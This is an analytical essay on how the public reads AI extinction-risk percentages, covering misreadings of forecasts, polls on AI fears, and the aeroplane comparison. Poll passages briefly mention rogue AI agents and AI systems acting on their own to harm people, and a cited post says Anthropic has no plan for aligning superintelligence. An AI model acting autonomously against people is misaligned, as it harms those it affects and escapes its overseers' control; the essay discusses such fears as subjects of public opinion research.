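For "A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow" (2005), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days that follow conditions like today's. New York was the only city where a majority gave this answer. In the four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 percent of the time, followed by rain in 30 percent of the area.

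These people's interpretations were understandable, because the forecast leaves out what the 30 percent is a percentage of. The phrase "a 10 percent chance of human extinction" leaves out the same information, so a reader could take the 10 percent as a share of people and conclude that AI might kill one person in ten.

Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) that some readers of US election forecasts mistook a candidate's chance of winning for the candidate's share of the vote. These readers would expect a landslide for a candidate with a 90 percent chance, who may be only a few points ahead. The researchers also found that forecasts of the chance of winning made people more certain of the result.

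If people read AI news in the same way, they could make the mistakes in this table.

| What the reader sees | Possible misreading | What the reader concludes |
|---|---|---|
| "A 10 percent chance of extinction" | AI will kill 10 percent of people | Terrible, but humanity survives |
| "A 5 percent chance of extinction" | 5 percent of researchers expect extinction | A fringe view |
| "Half of researchers see a 10 percent chance" | The chance is 50 percent | As likely as not |
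| "A 5 percent chance of extinction" | Survival is as good as certain | Nothing to worry about |

The mistakes would push opinion in different directions. Three of the four make the danger look smaller than the researchers' answers suggest, and one makes it look five times as large as the threshold in the slogan. Some journalists have confused the share of researchers with the chance of extinction in print, so some of their readers very likely have too.

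The rain and election studies can't show how often readers make these mistakes about extinction forecasts. People hear rain forecasts every day and can check them the next morning, whereas nobody has experience of extinction forecasts. Election readers can easily confuse a candidate's chance of winning with their vote share, but a headline about extinction may mention no share at all. It's also hard for anyone who knows the word "extinction" to read it as the death of one person in ten, though the vaguer "catastrophe" is easier to misread that way.

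Gigerenzer and colleagues recommended that forecasters say what class of events a percentage refers to, such as days like tomorrow. AI researchers can't follow this advice because there are no comparable cases in which to count how often AI caused extinction. Their figure expresses a degree of belief. A researcher who answers 10 percent thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. A headline could explain this, but none of the January 2024 headlines included a similar explanation.

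Researchers could test readers' understanding directly and inexpensively by showing randomly chosen groups a single sentence, such as "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction". They could then ask participants how many AI researchers out of 100 gave a chance of 10 percent or more, whether those researchers think extinction is more likely than not, and how many people would survive the event. They could show another group "5 percent chance" instead to find out whether the shorter headline is easier to misread.

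### What the polls measured

Pollsters have mostly asked people what they think about extinction, rather than what they think researchers have said. The results depend heavily on the wording.

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a think tank, polled 2,444 American adults. An estimated 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. Two months later, Jamie E and David_Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, reported a second Rethink Priorities poll, in which 2,407 adults gave the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage. The median was 15 percent and the mean 26 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent, and an estimated 13 percent of adults would answer exactly 0.

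The two polls' results are hard to reconcile. In April, about 66 percent of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, half gave a chance of 15 percent or more. If opinions had stayed the same, at least 16 percent of adults would have given both answers. The June question covered a longer period, which may explain some of the discrepancy. But Jamie E and David_Moss warn that people who answer in probabilities don't necessarily understand what their numbers imply, and the comparison gives that warning some support. People may also misunderstand the percentages they read.

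These numbers also suggest that "5 percent" could reassure many readers. The typical American in June 2023 gave a figure three times as high as the median researcher's. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that US voters rated 18 AI risks as both more likely and more harmful than experts did. A headline reporting 5 percent could therefore calm a reader who had guessed 15 percent and alarm one who had guessed 1 percent, even if both understood it perfectly.

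Polls about "concern" are even harder to interpret. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities discusses, 18 percent of Americans were very concerned, and 28 percent somewhat concerned, that AI might end the human race. People could have been reporting how likely they thought this was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72 percent said only a little or not at all.

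By September 2026 the proportion expressing concern was much higher. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Hubinger's post, reported that 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". People with almost any worry could agree with that wording, because a threat to survival needn't succeed and "could potentially" covers a one-in-a-million chance.

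| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI might end the human race | 18% very, 28% somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Jamie E and David_Moss, June 2023 | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |
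| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

The gap between the 46 percent who were concerned in 2023 and the 73 percent in 2026 can't be credited to the headlines about Hubinger, because the questions differ too much and a lot else happened in the three years between them. In its release, Quinnipiac mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which had also been in the news.

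Quinnipiac had a recent baseline for one question. In September, 53 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported 55 percent in March. One of the most widely read warnings about AI came between the two polls, and the answers hardly changed. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life, but these figures don't show that they did.

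Answers to this question also depend on its wording. Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent of Americans chose that. Only 39 percent said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The result can't show how many had extinction in mind, because harm also includes a chatbot encouraging a suicide or a self-driving car hitting someone.

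Even if a later poll found a clear jump in concern right after a headline about a 10 percent risk, it would not show what readers took the number to mean. People who told a pollster they were "very concerned" could have read the headline in different ways. One might believe that a company had calculated the odds, another that one person in ten will die, and a third might have understood the figure as the researcher intended. A fourth might not have noticed the number and be reacting to the words "kill all humans".

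Awareness was also growing before September. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI rose from 6.9 percent to 12.3 percent by April 2023. (Its summary gives the increase as 178 percent, but it was 78 percent.) A later post by the group put the share at 24 percent in a sample of 300 Americans. Anyone who measured concern only after Hubinger's post could easily mistake this longer trend for an effect of the post.

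Naming a danger to people also makes them more likely to choose it. From a 2024 British survey of 1,452 adults, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent would name AI among the three most likely causes of extinction without a prompt. When YouGov gave people a list the year before, 17 percent picked AI, even though the list lowered the figures for climate change. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry about looking silly if they bring it up. A headline that mentions AI can therefore make the idea respectable even to readers who forget the percentage at once.

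Poll results are as easy to distort as researchers' estimates. Android Central reported that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, based on an October 2025 poll that YouGov carried out for Yahoo. In the same poll, 61 percent of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". A person can believe both, but together the results suggest that many people called several quite different futures "likely", which is a weaker claim than expecting any one of them.

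### The aeroplane comparison

In their 2023 New York Times essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half of the engineers who built it said there was a 10 percent chance it would crash and kill everyone on board. They wrote that the companies building large language models are racing to put all of humanity on that plane.

The image explains the survey result better than a bare percentage does. It keeps the share of worried engineers separate from the chance of disaster, so nobody will think that 10 percent of the passengers die or that only 10 percent of the engineers are worried. It also shows why a risk well below one half can be unacceptable, and that the people who build a technology can expose everyone else to its dangers.

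Comparing AI to a plane that might crash brings in facts about flying that don't apply to AI. People know what a plane crash is, but ESPAI's questions left out how the disaster would happen and also covered disempowerment, which people might survive.

Aviation also has a safety record, with fatal crashes on fewer than one airline flight in a million. An engineer who gives a plane a 10 percent chance of a fatal crash is therefore calling it at least 100,000 times as dangerous as usual, and you would assume the engineer had found a serious flaw, such as a crack in the wing. An AI researcher has no normal rate to start from. The researcher may have found a specific flaw, or may have answered 10 percent because 1 and 50 both seemed too confident.

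Engineers can settle many of their doubts about a plane by bending a wing until it breaks, running an engine for thousands of hours and flying without passengers. Researchers can test today's AI models for dangerous behaviour, but they can't run a trial of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and a trial that ended in extinction would leave no one to use the results. The survey respondents gave their opinions, whereas half of a plane's engineers would probably be reporting test results.

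The plane comparison also puts the risk into a flight of a few hours, while ESPAI's questions allowed at least a century. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a hundred years is about 1 in 365,000 per day, which feels very different from boarding a plane that may crash this afternoon. The risk from AI probably wouldn't be spread evenly, though. If most of it falls in the few years when companies first build superintelligence, the comparison to a single dangerous flight is more accurate.

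A passenger who refuses to board a plane may lose little more than a holiday. If a country refuses to develop advanced AI, it may give up new medicines and other benefits, and another country may build the same systems anyway. "Would you board?" is therefore an easier question than the one governments face, though this doesn't make a 10 percent risk acceptable.

In Axios's version, Boeing's head of safety warns of a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft "ends in catastrophe". This fits Hubinger's post better in some ways, because it has one worried insider instead of half the profession, and a passenger could sensibly take today's flight and still want regulators to stop the new model. However, the catastrophe is vaguer. A one-in-ten chance that some aircraft of a new generation crashes would be unremarkable, since most widely used models have had a fatal accident. Readers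 will assume the worse meaning, a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for each flight or for everyone aboard, because the comparison makes little sense otherwise.

### An alarm or an admission of ignorance

Axios noted that a percentage outsiders hear as an alarm may mostly express uncertainty inside a lab. Gold explains that technical people often put numbers on uncertain beliefs so that they can compare them and adjust them as they learn more, and that such a number needn't come from data or a model.

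The two readings are easier to reconcile than they sound. Imagine two researchers who both answer 10 percent. One has studied a particular way for AI to fail and thinks it would end in extinction one time in ten. The other thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the whole worry rests on a mistake and a 20 percent chance that it doesn't, in which case extinction is as likely as not:

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 50% = 10%.

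Someone deciding today whether to build the technology would have the same reason for caution in both cases. The second researcher's uncertainty doesn't make the 10 percent any smaller, so it would be wrong to take "we don't really know" as reassurance. The uncertainty matters more if there is time to investigate, because good evidence could move the second researcher's estimate to almost 0 or to 50 percent, while the first researcher's might stay near 10.

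People who hear a percentage only as an alarm may overestimate how much the speaker knows. If they hear only uncertainty, they may not realize how dangerous the speaker thinks the technology is. Hubinger probably intended to convey some alarm and some uncertainty, since he gave a minimum instead of an exact figure and wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

Polls on what Americans want done about AI don't show which reading is more common. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred that they slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Few people would want the plane in the Times essay only to fly more slowly, so most Americans may not see AI as that plane. But they might also accept the 10 percent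 figure and think the benefits are worth the risk, or they might never have heard the figure.

Kestin and Soares asked the audience of a talk about the end of humanity how confident they were in their own estimates of its likelihood. Before the talk, when the average estimate was already about 50 percent, only 17 percent were "very" or "completely" confident in their answer. Afterwards, 28 percent were. Most of the audience put the chance at 40 percent or more, but few treated their figure as something they knew.
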